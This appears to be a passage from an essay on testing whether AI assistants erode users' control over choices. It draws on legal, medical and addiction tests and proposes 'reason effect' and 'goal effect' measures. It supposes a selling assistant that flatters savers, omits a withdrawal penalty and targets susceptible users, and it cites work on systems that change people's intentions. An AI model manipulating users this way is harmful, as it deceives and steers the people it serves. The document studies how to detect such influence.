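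Graff's second condition offers a way to start testing for the slow change, because he regards coherence as partly historical. A person who has taken on a project should either follow it through or knowingly give it up, and she may change her plans in response to new experience. Maya had planned to buy a flat. If she can say when she dropped the plan and why, that is some evidence that the change was her own. If the plan simply faded during her conversations with the assistant, the tester has a reason to read them, though people also lose interest in old plans without anyone influencing them.

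## How do law and medicine already test control over a choice?

Judges and doctors regularly decide whether someone has control over a choice. Some of their methods come close to testing reasons-responsiveness, and one is about a century older than Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

### The policeman at the elbow

In the nineteenth century, a witness told the English judge Lord Bramwell that a prisoner had once killed a cat on an impulse he could not resist. Bramwell asked whether the man would have killed it if a policeman had been present. When the witness said no, Bramwell replied that the impulse was irresistible only when no policeman was there.

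When a defendant pleads insanity, American prosecutors have long asked expert witnesses whether he would have committed the crime with a policeman standing beside him. The Michigan Court of Appeals considered what the answer can prove in *People of MI v Damon Andrew Jackson* (2001). Under Michigan law, a defendant is legally insane if mental illness or intellectual disability leaves him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct is wrong or to keep it within the law. These two capacities roughly match receptivity and reactivity. The policeman question is about reactivity, since it adds one powerful reason to hold back and changes nothing else.

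The court held that if a defendant would have gone ahead even with a policeman beside him, that is strong evidence that he had lost control of himself. But a defendant who would have stopped may still lack substantial capacity to control himself, because even a very ill person can sometimes wait until the danger of immediate capture has passed. A policeman is seldom present, so the legal question is whether the defendant could have obeyed the law without one.

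The policeman has the same role as the burning house in Mele's case of Fred, and the court's ruling is another reason to doubt Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece".

Jackson had abused his son, and his own expert conceded that Jackson would not have done so with a court deputy in the room. The trial judge treated this concession as almost decisive, which the appeal court considered a mistake. It upheld the conviction anyway, partly because Jackson had said he could control himself in front of people and had taken the boy where nobody else in the house would hear. This evidence was better because it concerned situations he met in ordinary life, and a test of Maya's control needs similar evidence.

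### Why some courts stopped testing self-control

Robert Lyons became addicted to painkillers that doctors had prescribed, and prosecutors charged him with obtaining narcotics by fraud. He argued that addiction had taken away his capacity to obey the law. In *United States v. Lyons* (1984), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dropped self-control from its insanity test and kept only the ability to appreciate that an act is wrong. Congress made a similar change for all federal courts later that year, though some states, including Michigan, still consider self-control.

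The court's main objection was that nobody could measure self-control. It quoted the American Psychiatric Association's statement that the line between an irresistible impulse and one not resisted is "probably no sharper than between twilight and dusk". The court also worried about invented excuses and confused juries, and it thought most psychotic defendants who lacked self-control would also fail the test of appreciation. It was willing to reconsider if someone found reliable tools for measuring volition. Rubin (1984), dissenting in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Robert Lyons, Defendant-appellant*, replied that a state that punishes someone for conduct he could not avoid "imposes punishment without fault".

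The court's objection doesn't refute Rubin's point, because a capacity can be real and still be hard to measure. The difficulty is also smaller for someone testing an AI system. A court must judge one defendant's past act, and it can't rerun the crime with a policeman present. A tester can run the same kind of conversation with hundreds of savers, half of them at a 2% fee and half at 6%. The tester still won't know whether Maya couldn't resist the flattery or just didn't, but can find out how much less savers respond to fees when the assistant flatters them.

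Few defendants depend on the self-control part of the test alone. Donohue, Arya and colleagues studied 416 defendants whom hospital evaluators had assessed as not criminally responsible. In 44 cases (11%), impaired self-control was the only ground. Some evaluators did not adequately explain what data they had based their opinions on.

Evaluators also disagree with one another. Hawaii's courts appoint three independent evaluators in each felony case, which let researchers compare their opinions. According to The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013), all three agreed about the defendant's sanity in 55% of cases, compared with the 31% expected by chance. They agreed in 71% of cases on fitness to stand trial, a better-defined question about the defendant's present state. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*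 cites a meta-analysis that put agreement on sanity at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hawaii's test covers both appreciation and self-control, so its figures can't show that self-control is harder to judge.

The Hawaiian evaluators agreed least often, in 53% of cases, on whether patients acquitted by reason of insanity were ready to leave hospital. Researchers surveyed 46 evaluators and found them almost evenly split on what the law required them to decide. People judging AI influence would have the same trouble if they were told to look for "loss of control" but not which reasons to vary.

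The courts released 43 of these patients. Within three years, 71% of those the evaluators had disagreed about were back in hospital, compared with 35% of those all three had judged ready. The sample is small, but disagreement among evaluators may be a sign that a case is borderline.

### Scoring the capacity to consent

A doctor who recommends an operation needs to know whether the patient is capable of agreeing to it or refusing it. One widely studied way to find out is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a 15-to-20-minute interview. The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, then asks about both. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the four abilities the interviewer scores.

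| Ability | What the interviewer looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The patient grasps her condition and the treatment's benefits and risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | She accepts that the information applies to her and that treatment might help | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | She compares the options and their effects on her life, and her choice follows from her own explanation | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | She states clearly what she wants | 0–2 |

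Each answer earns two points if it is adequate, one if partly adequate and none if inadequate. As *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out, the manual gives no total score or pass mark, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. The clinician has to decide how much ability is enough.

Raters agree closely on the scores. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists rated each of 39 inpatients, and their agreement on the four abilities ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 is perfect. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* reports agreement above 0.946 between trained psychiatrists who interviewed patients together.

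These results are far better than Hawaii's, but the task was easier. The psychiatrists scored answers to set questions about the present, whereas the Hawaiian evaluators had to judge a past state of mind. Two people who hear the same answers should also give similar scores. Even so, the results suggest that trained people can score someone's grasp of reasons consistently once the questions are fixed, which is encouraging for a test of Maya's receptivity.

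The interview is a much weaker test of reactivity. Solomon, who wept because he couldn't get out of bed to shower, might have scored well on all four abilities. *Problems of Control* (Craigie and Davies, 2018) examines the same gap in the law of England and Wales. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain, or "use or weigh" the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. The Act's test doesn't mention self-control, so some scholars think it misses people who understand their reasons but can't act on them. Stephen Morse disagrees because he thinks loss of control is itself a failure of reasoning. For example, someone with an intense craving may be unable to think about anything else.

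English judges have used the word "weigh" to take account of self-control. They have often found that patients with severe anorexia lack the capacity to refuse treatment, because the fear of gaining weight overpowers every other consideration.

One patient, known as Ms X, had both anorexia and alcohol dependence. The court found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to make decisions about her drinking, even though the drinking could kill her. The medical experts had said her drinking was "responsive to events", since she seemed to choose when to drink more or less. She also took account of the calories in alcohol. Craigie and Davies find this reasoning puzzling, because her concern about calories came from the same fear of gaining weight that had undermined her capacity to make decisions about her anorexia.

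They suggest that the judge thought either that Ms X responded to enough reasons or that any response at all was sufficient. If he thought the second, he was applying something like weak responsiveness. Her case shows that this standard can work badly, because it would count the effect of one disorder as evidence that she had control over another.

English criminal courts once took a similarly strict view of alcoholics who killed and pleaded diminished responsibility, a defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. In *Tandy*, the trial judge told the jury that any choice about whether to drink that day was "fatal to this defence". Courts took this view even though the defence explicitly covers self-control. In 2008 the Court of Appeal accepted that giving in to a craving can be involuntary even when the drinker makes a choice. Craigie and Davies conclude that the wording of such tests matters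 less than how judges interpret them, and they suspect that judges' attitudes to drinkers influence how they do so.

### Cocaine or five dollars

Addiction researchers can vary a reason and watch what people do. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration* describes a typical design. A cocaine user receives a free 12 mg dose of smoked cocaine so that she knows what is on offer. She then chooses nine times between another dose and $5, and must press a computer key repeatedly to get her choice. The number of presses needed for the drug rises during the session.

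In experiments of this kind, users' choice between cocaine and money depends on the dose. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* takes this as evidence that users are pursuing a goal, since they won't work or pay for cocaine when they expect little from it. Some clinics rely on the same sensitivity in a treatment called contingency management, which gives patients vouchers, prizes or cash each time a urine test shows no trace of the drug. A patient who gives up the drug for a voucher has shown that she can refuse it under those conditions.

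The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu go further. They conclude that people dependent on heroin are never compelled to take it, because they can respond to strong incentives not to. The Fifth Circuit made a similar point about Lyons, saying that addicts exercise "reasoned choice" because they could enter treatment instead.

This evidence refutes the idea that addicts have no control, but it doesn't show that they have full control. One user might give up a dose for $5 and another only for $500, and both would count as responding to price. The reward in the experiment is also guaranteed and immediate, while the reasons to stop using cocaine, such as keeping a job or a marriage, are often distant or uncertain. Someone may respond to the money but not to these reasons. Responding to an incentive also doesn't have to involve recognising a reason. Laboratory animals take less of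 a drug when they have to work harder for it or when the dose is smaller, but few people would say that they weigh reasons for and against taking it.

Jeanette Kennett, whom Craigie and Davies quote, describes compulsion as motivation that is largely unaffected by a person's own values and by ordinary techniques of self-control. On this account, compelled behaviour can still be intentional and respond to incentives. So a father who wants to stop using drugs for his children's sake, but manages it only while a clinic pays him, has some control over his drug use, though his own values have little effect on it. Similarly, if Maya would refuse the fund over a 20% fee but not over the penalty that threatens her plan to buy a flat, the assistant may have left her responsive to the wrong things.

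The experiments also give a practical reason to observe choices instead of asking about them. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder* finds that people's reports of a drug's effects are often poor predictors of whether they will take it in the laboratory. Maya may sincerely say that fees matter to her, but a tester will learn more by raising the fee and seeing whether her choice changes.

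### From the person to the influence

Maya would pass all of these tests in most versions of her conversation. She isn't mentally ill, and she can explain a fee and compare two products. A capacity interview would be especially bad at detecting one-sided truth, because the interviewer starts by telling the patient the relevant facts. An interviewer would tell Maya about the penalty and then find that she understood it. The MacCAT-T also doesn't measure outside pressure. *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder* studied both capacity and pressure, and gave patients a separate questionnaire about their experience of admission.

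The European Union's AI Act comes closer to Maya's problem because it regulates the influence. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that meet several conditions together. Following the breakdown by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system is banned if:

1. it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
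3. they do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have;
4. the result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition requires a regulator to ask what the person would have decided without the technique, a comparison that Fischer and Ravizza's theory lacks. The words "or effect" mean that nobody has to prove that the company wanted to distort behaviour, although "purposefully" in the first condition may still require intent for manipulative techniques.

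The harm condition makes the ban narrower than a test of control. The ban would probably cover an assistant that cost Maya the deposit on her flat, but not the e-book sellers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Reserving a ban for serious harm makes sense, but a measure of control should give the same result whether she loses $20 or $20,000.

The wording leaves open how much impairment is "appreciable". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help companies and regulators apply the ban. They are well over 100 pages long, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* reported that, when the Commission announced the guidelines, an official said they were not legally binding. Among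 other practices, they rule out using AI to trick a website's visitors into spending money.

Enforcement has barely begun. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced the end of its first inspections for banned practices in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Telemarketing was among the industries it inspected, but the Act bans several practices, so the inspections may not have concerned manipulation. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the rules. An amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026 added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains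 in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The new bans don't clarify how a regulator should measure an impaired decision.

### The average consumer and the trusted adviser

Much of the language in Article 5(1)(a) comes from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which defines material distortion in nearly the same words. Under that directive, a court usually considers how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a trader targets a particular group, the court considers an average member of that group. The court therefore doesn't have to examine each customer's state of mind, and this approach fits a test that compares groups of savers.

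But an AI assistant can treat each customer differently. Suppose it flatters only the one saver in twenty who is likely to fall for flattery, and gives everyone else balanced evidence. Most savers would decide well, so a test that reported only the average effect would show almost nothing. A tester would have to look separately at the savers the assistant flattered.

Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts in England and other common-law countries can cancel a gift or contract if one person obtained it by abusing another's trust. When a client relies on an adviser and then makes a deal in the adviser's favour that is otherwise hard to explain, the court can presume undue influence. The adviser must then prove that the client decided freely, often by showing that the client had independent advice.

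In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it most of her property. One of its rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without permission. She had known what she was giving away and had wanted to give it, and nobody had shown that the head of the sisterhood had behaved badly. The Court of Appeal still thought she would have been entitled to recover what remained of her gifts if she had not waited years to claim it.

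This test comes closest of those here to the slow-change version of Maya's conversation. A judge would consider the months of growing trust, who gained from the investment, and whether Maya had talked to anyone else before making it, but wouldn't need to know what the assistant intended. The doctrine developed around human advisers such as solicitors and clergy, so a court would have to decide whether trust in an assistant counts as trust in the company behind it. A tester can still use the question about independent advice by having some savers talk to an unconnected adviser before they decide.

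### Choosing the reasons and the threshold

These tests differ partly because different things depend on their results.

| Test | Reasons that matter | How much response is enough | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insanity in Michigan | Legal and moral reasons against the crime | "Substantial capacity" | Whether the defendant is criminally responsible |
| MacCAT-T | Facts about one illness and its treatment | The clinician decides | Whether the patient can decide for herself |
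| Cocaine or money | Dose, effort and cash | No threshold, only a degree | What researchers learn about drug use |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Whatever an informed decision requires | No "appreciable" impairment that leads to significant harm | Whether a company may sell or use the system |
| Undue influence | Whatever bears on the gift or contract | A free decision, often after independent advice | Whether the gift or contract stands |

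For Maya's fund, the relevant reasons are the facts she hears in the balanced version of her conversation. The right threshold depends on what will happen to an assistant that fails. A developer might investigate after a small drop in savers' responsiveness to the penalty, because investigating takes little effort. A regulator would need a larger drop, and evidence of harm, before taking the product off the market. Both should choose their thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise they risk deciding how much control is enough based on their opinion of the people involved, as Craigie and Davies suspect judges do.

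## How can responsiveness to reasons be turned into a measurement?

To set a threshold in advance, a developer or regulator needs a scale. Fischer and Ravizza don't provide one, because on their theory a mechanism either is moderately reasons-responsive or isn't. Other philosophers treat responsiveness as a matter of degree, and some of their proposals are much easier to quantify than others.

### How near, how strong or how often

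Coates and Swenson compare Marcia, the depressed woman who failed to collect a friend from the airport, with Thomas, who breaks the same promise to watch one of his favourite films on television. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet the moderate standard. Yet Thomas seems more to blame. Coates and Swenson's explanation is that less would have had to be different for him to act on a good reason to go. He might have gone if a less appealing film had been on, whereas Marcia needed something like the fire. On their view, a person is more reactive the more closely the actual situation resembles the nearest one in which she would act on a sufficient reason.

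Coates and Swenson grade receptivity separately from reactivity, by the range of reasons a person recognises and by how much sense her pattern of recognition makes. Larry, who has little money to spare, thinks Super Bowl tickets over $1,000 are too expensive but doesn't object to tickets over $500. His pattern isn't irrational, but it makes less sense than that of someone equally short of money who objects to both. A person can do well on receptivity and badly on reactivity, or the reverse. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a shop, and either would have held back if they had known about the security cameras. Coates and Swenson count them as equally reactive but think Alexandra is less responsible, because a normal 14-year-old has a weaker grasp of moral reasons.

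Nearness can mislead because it partly depends on things unrelated to the person. Suppose Alan eats a slice of cake that a colleague has poisoned, and she came very close to warning him. A situation in which Alan hears about the poison and leaves the cake alone is then very near, but his colleague's hesitation doesn't make him any more responsive to reasons. Similarly, the fund's directors coming within one vote of raising its fees doesn't make Maya any more responsive to fees.

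Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, instead grades a person's capacity to choose otherwise by how strongly she would have had to want to. This is like finding the price at which a cocaine user gives up a dose. A tester could raise the fund's fee step by step and record the fee at which each saver stops buying. Someone who stops at 3% would count as more responsive than someone who stops at 15%.

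The most practical option for a tester is to take the realistic situations in which a person has a sufficient reason to refuse and measure the proportion in which the person does refuse. She can estimate that proportion from a sample, whereas nobody can measure the distance between Maya's actual evening and a merely possible one.

Another way to grade responsibility, which builds on Sartorio's theory, looks at what caused the action. A person is more responsible the more her action was due to reasons for it and the absence of reasons against it, and the less it was due to anything else. Suppose a child leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two later. The promised marshmallow helped him hold out, but so did a quiet room, and he would have given in if something had distracted him. He therefore deserves only part of the credit. Maya's purchase may likewise be due partly to the low fee and partly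 to the assistant's compliments.

### Watching one person over time

A tester can also measure responsiveness without considering possible situations. One proposal, meant to replace the moderate standard within Fischer and Ravizza's theory, is to observe how a mechanism actually behaves over a period and judge whether it responds to reasons often enough. If Maya's assistant has recommended thirty products this year, and ten of them had a serious drawback, a tester can count how many of the ten she turned down.

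The proposal leaves open how long the period should be. A short period contains too few choices, but over a long one Maya and her assistant may both change, and the count would then mix several mechanisms. In ordinary life, the products with serious drawbacks may also be the ones the assistant praised most, and then a tester couldn't tell whether Maya overlooked the drawbacks or gave way to the praise. Some decisions, such as moving all one's savings, come up too rarely to count. Observation over time therefore suits small, frequent choices, while testing large ones requires comparing groups of people.

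### The reason effect

In a group, responsiveness to a reason shows up as the difference the reason makes to how often people choose something. Call this the reason effect:

reason effect = P(choice | reason favours it) − P(choice | reason opposes it)

P(choice | reason favours it) is the probability that a person makes the choice when the reason favours it and everything else stays the same. Experimenters routinely report treatment effects as differences between such probabilities, but this report introduces the name and this use of the difference, and neither is standard in the literature.

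A reason effect of 1 means that everyone makes the choice when the reason favours it and nobody does when the reason opposes it. At 0 the reason makes no difference, and below 0 people make the choice more often when the reason opposes it. A reason effect near 1 requires people to choose the fund when it is good and refuse it when it is bad, much as Nozick's theory of knowledge holds that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

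In a hypothetical experiment, several thousand savers each have $20,000 that, unlike Maya, they won't need for five years, so the early-withdrawal penalty hardly matters and the main question is the fee. A tester randomly assigns half the savers a 2% fee and the other half a 6% fee. We assume the fund is worth buying at 2% but not at 6%. Some savers decide alone, while others talk to an assistant that is given the true fee and instructed either to sell the fund or to inform people about it. The tester holds these instructions fixed, but what the assistant tells each saver can change with the fee.

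| Help the savers get | Buy at 2% | Buy at 6% | Average | Reason effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Selling assistant | 85% | 75% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Informing assistant | 85% | 10% | 47.5% | 0.75 |

Both assistants get 85% of savers to buy at a 2% fee, so a tester who looked only at that fee would think them equally good. At 6%, the selling assistant almost quadruples the number who buy, so the fee has almost no effect on savers' decisions. The informing assistant barely changes how many people buy overall. A tester who counted changed minds would think it had almost no influence, but it makes savers 50% more responsive to the fee than they were alone.

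Because the two fees are equally common, the reason effect also gives the share of savers who choose well. This is the average of the share who buy at 2% and the share who refuse at 6%, which equals (1 + reason effect) ÷ 2. It is 75% for savers on their own, 87.5% with the informing assistant and 55% with the selling one, only slightly above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The conversion works only when, at each fee, the same choice is right for everyone. If some savers had good reason to buy even at 6%, the reason effect would still measure their response to the fee, but not how well they chose.

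### The goal effect

A reason effect of 0.10 shows that the fee has nearly stopped mattering, but it doesn't show what has taken its place. A second construction measures how far people's choices follow the influencer's wishes. Call it the goal effect:

goal effect = P(choice | influencer wants it) − P(choice | influencer opposes it)

This time the tester keeps the facts the same and changes only the goal, rewriting the selling assistant's instructions so that it tries to talk savers out of the fund. Suppose that 20% of savers now buy at the 2% fee and 10% at the 6% fee, an average of 15%. The average with the selling instructions was 80%, so the goal effect is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and it is the same at each fee. Changing the goal therefore affects these savers' decisions six and a half times as much as changing the fee.

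A goal effect of *g* at the high fee limits the selling assistant's reason effect to 1 − *g*. For example, if the goal effect is 0.65 at the 6% fee, then at least 65% of savers must buy at that fee when the assistant is selling. At most 100% can buy at 2%, so the selling assistant's reason effect can't be higher than 0.35. A small goal effect doesn't guarantee a large reason effect, though. People who buy at any fee, no matter what anyone tells them, have a goal effect of 0 and a reason effect of 0.

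The goal effect also detects flattery that a test of fees alone would miss. In the earlier example, flattery led 30 more savers in every 100 to buy at each fee, while the reason effect stayed at 0.30. Even if an assistant with the opposite instructions had no influence, the goal effect would be 0.30.

Because the tester sets the goal, she doesn't have to decide whether an AI system has intentions. Pepp and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by asking why an influence occurs. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used a related design with 233 participants, comparing a neutral agent with two manipulative ones. But testers outside a company usually can't rewrite the instructions it gives its AI system. They could instead compare products that earn the company a commission with similar products that don't, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

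Bias can also come from training. If training on sales figures has taught an assistant to push funds whatever its instructions are, changing the instructions will have little effect. The goal effect will then be small despite the bias, and the tester will detect the bias only by comparing the assistant's users with savers who decided alone.

### Recognising the fee and acting on it

A low reason effect doesn't show which part of reasons-responsiveness has failed. Savers who buy at 6% may not have realised that the fee is high, which is a problem of receptivity. Or they may have realised it and bought anyway, which suggests a problem of reactivity. The tester has to ask savers whether they realised the fee was high to find out which happened.

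She should begin with an open question, such as what reasons there are for and against choosing the fund, to see whether savers mention the fee unprompted. Asking whether a 6% fee bothered them would give away the answer, much as a capacity interviewer does by explaining the facts first. To learn how they weigh the fee, she can then ask, for example, how much faster the fund would have to grow each year at a 6% fee to be as good as it is at 2%. The answer is roughly four percentage points, so a saver who says half a point has noticed the fee without grasping how much it matters. Asking about several fees would show whether a saver's answers form a sensible pattern or one more like Larry's.

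The answers can distinguish assistants that have the same reason effect. Suppose 100 savers talk to the selling assistant about the fund at 6%, and 75 of them buy. If 70 of the 100 name the fee as a serious drawback, including all 25 who didn't buy, then 45 people bought despite recognising the problem. If only 30 name it, including the same 25, then 5 people bought despite recognising the problem and the other 70 buyers did not recognise it. A developer might respond to the first result by making the assistant less pushy, and to the second by making it state the fee clearly.

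Savers who buy despite a drawback haven't always failed to react to it, since something else may outweigh it. So the tester should also question savers who decided without the assistant. If they recognise the fee as a drawback about as often as the assistant's users but seldom buy, the assistant has probably weakened its users' reactivity.

Asking questions before the decision draws attention to the fee, and asking them afterwards invites people to justify what they did. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that the preferences they express depend on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. The safest design is to have one group answer the questions without deciding and a similar group decide without answering them. But then the tester can't tell which buyers had recognised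 the problem, so she can't distinguish the 45 from the 5.

### What an average hides

Each saver sees the fund at only one fee, so the tester can't observe what that person would have done at the other. The selling assistant's reason effect of 0.10 could mean that 10 savers in 100 buy only at the low fee, 75 buy at either fee and 15 refuse at either. It could also mean that 25 buy only at the low fee, 15 buy only at the high fee and 60 buy at either. In both cases, 85% buy at the low fee and 75% at the high fee. Or every saver may be slightly less likely to buy at the high fee, with nobody's choice depending entirely on the fee.

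So Maya might be one of the few savers who still respond fully to the fee. To find out, a tester would have to watch many of her smaller choices over time and assume that she treats her savings the same way as her shopping.

Reason effects can also be small because nearly everyone makes the same choice. If 98% of savers buy a very good fund at a 2% fee and 94% still buy it at 6%, the reason effect is only 0.04, though those savers may be weighing the fee well. The effect is also small when a fund is so bad that almost nobody buys it. The tester should therefore choose fees that divide savers when they decide alone.

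The choice between subtracting percentages and comparing odds can change the result, especially near the ends of the scale. In the flattery example, the share of savers who bought rose from 40% to 70% at the low fee and from 10% to 40% at the high fee. Subtracting the high-fee share from the low-fee share gives a reason effect of 0.30 both before and after the flattery. But the odds of buying were six times as high at the low fee as at the high fee before the flattery, and only three and a half times as high after it. By that measure, flattery made savers less responsive. Neither method is uniquely correct, so the tester should publish all four percentages so that readers can calculate both.

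### Compared with what, and by whose reasons?

The selling assistant lowers the reason effect from 0.50 to 0.10 compared with savers who decide alone. But deciding alone could mean deciding with the fund's brochure, with a search engine or with nothing. It might also be the wrong baseline. If most savers would otherwise have talked to a salesman paid on commission, who leaves them with a reason effect of 0.05, the selling assistant is a slight improvement on what usually happens. It is still much worse than the informing assistant, which the company could have offered instead.

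Nozick faced the same choice of baseline when analyzing threats. A tester can report both comparisons. The salesman is the right baseline for deciding whether savers are better off now that the assistant exists. The informing assistant is the better baseline for deciding whether the company treats savers acceptably, because it shows how much of the loss the company could have avoided.

Someone also has to list the reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022) discusses a similar choice about which human reasons machines should be designed to respond to. Many researchers have taken "reasons" to mean intentions, plans or whatever else moves people. Veluwenkamp argues that a machine should follow normative reasons instead, because theories of reasons-responsiveness were always about those. Manipulated people still act on beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they neither recognise nor act on the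 good reasons that apply to them.

The argument applies even more strongly to a test of the person. If the tester listed whatever reasons savers said had moved them, an assistant that taught people to buy because "clever people are signing up" would have helped set the standard it was tested against. The list should therefore contain facts that really count for or against the choice. But if an expert decided what Maya ought to care about, the test would have the same problem as Wolf's theory.

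A reasonable compromise is to ask savers what they want before they use the assistant, and then list the facts that bear on those aims. If Maya says she wants to buy a flat next year, the penalty goes on the list, whether or not the tester approves of her plan. The tester should publish the list before the experiment so that nobody can drop the reasons on which the assistant does badly.

Some of these reasons are closer to the choice than others. Veluwenkamp describes how Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio place a driver's reasons on a scale from near (such as wanting to leave the motorway) to distant (such as wanting to sleep well and do a good job the next day). Maya's fee is near the choice, and her plan to buy a flat is further away. She could respond perfectly to the fee while ignoring the plan, so a tester should vary facts relevant to each.

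### Following a reliable adviser

Suppose another assistant tells savers to buy when the fee is 2% and not to buy when it is 6%, without giving reasons, and 95% follow its advice. Then 95% buy at the low fee and 5% at the high one, so the reason effect is 0.90. This is higher than the effect for the informing assistant, even though most of these savers couldn't say what the fee was.

They are deferring, which means accepting a judgement because of who or what gave it. This can be sensible, since most people can't check a doctor's reasoning about a drug and may do better by trusting the doctor. So a test that treated all deference as lost control would fail much good advice. But the savers' high score depends entirely on the assistant's honesty. If the company changed the assistant's instructions and 95% of savers still followed its advice, the goal effect would be 0.90.

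For someone who defers, the important reason is the adviser's reliability, so the tester can vary what savers are told about it. She might tell half of them that the assistant's past recommendations were right nine times out of ten, and the other half that they were right only five times out of ten. If 95% of the first group and 50% of the second follow its advice, savers are responding to a good reason for trusting it. If 93% of the second group follow it, they would probably follow almost any adviser that sounded equally confident.

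That comparison shows only that savers can respond to a track record when they hear about it. In ordinary use they may never hear about it, just as Maya never hears of the penalty in the one-sided version of her conversation. The tester should also compare two assistants that actually differ in reliability, and let savers learn only what they normally would. If savers follow both equally, their trust doesn't respond to how reliable the assistant is.

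### Existing measures of something else

The best-known attempt to turn reasons-responsiveness into a technical requirement applies it to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory and asked when autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and similar systems are under "meaningful human control". As Veluwenkamp explains, they set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to have the right abilities and be aware of her role and responsibility.

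The tracking condition in effect extends the mechanism behind an action to include the machine, which is sensible for a car but gives odd results for Maya. A service could move her money by itself, buying when fees are low and selling when they rise, exactly as her plans require. It would track her reasons very well, but she would make no choice, so there would be no reason effect to measure. She may be happy with the arrangement and may have agreed to it freely, but a service can track her reasons without leaving her able to respond to them.

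Engineers have gone further in measuring machines' responsiveness than in measuring people's. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) express reasons such as obeying the law as mathematical functions and score a vehicle's possible paths by how well each fits them. The method gives different people's priorities adjustable weights and includes a term that discourages any path that leaves someone out entirely. A tester who combined several reason effects into one score would need a similar safeguard, or an assistant could hide the penalty and still score well by being very clear about the fee. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether the decisions of AI models that process images and text respond systematically to explicit human reasons. This is close to measuring a reason effect, except that the model makes the choice rather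 than a person.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies the person more directly. Drivers in a simulator share control with an automated car in two different ways during dangerous overtaking manoeuvres, and the study examines how objective measurements relate to the drivers' own sense of control. That sense is worth knowing about, but it can't replace a test of responsiveness, because Maya may feel entirely in control while she buys a fund whose penalty nobody has mentioned.

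Safety engineers organise evidence like this into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Assurance cases became a formal requirement in Britain's offshore industry after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. A developer would have to support the claim, among others, that the system respects people's capacity to act on their own reasons and motives. The paper lists several threats to this capacity, including undue nudging and misinformation. It also lists the risk that a system might react to different reasons from those its human supervisor would act on, which recalls the tracking condition.

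Their template is a way to argue about autonomy rather than measure it, and reason and goal effects could supply some of the evidence. The template also requires developers to describe how constraints on autonomy affect different groups. This would help with the problem of averages, because a company would have to show whether, for example, its assistant steers older savers more than younger ones.

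Other researchers want AI systems to consider human agency when choosing what to do. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that a system built to satisfy people's intentions can make its task easier by changing those intentions. They proposed making the preservation of agency a separate goal. A system would predict how its actions might reduce people's control over their future, and would be penalized for any loss. In their simulations, a system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggested fixed limits on how far a system may influence values.

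Such a penalty depends on a forecast, whereas a reason effect depends on choices people have made. A forecast would be valuable because it might prevent harm that a tester could only discover later. But Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of this evaluation themselves, so an assistant that misjudged its own influence would also misjudge the penalty. The penalty also measures loss of control over one's future, not how well someone responds to reasons. Maya's control might shrink because she has sensibly committed her savings to a flat, even though she responded very well to the reasons for doing so.

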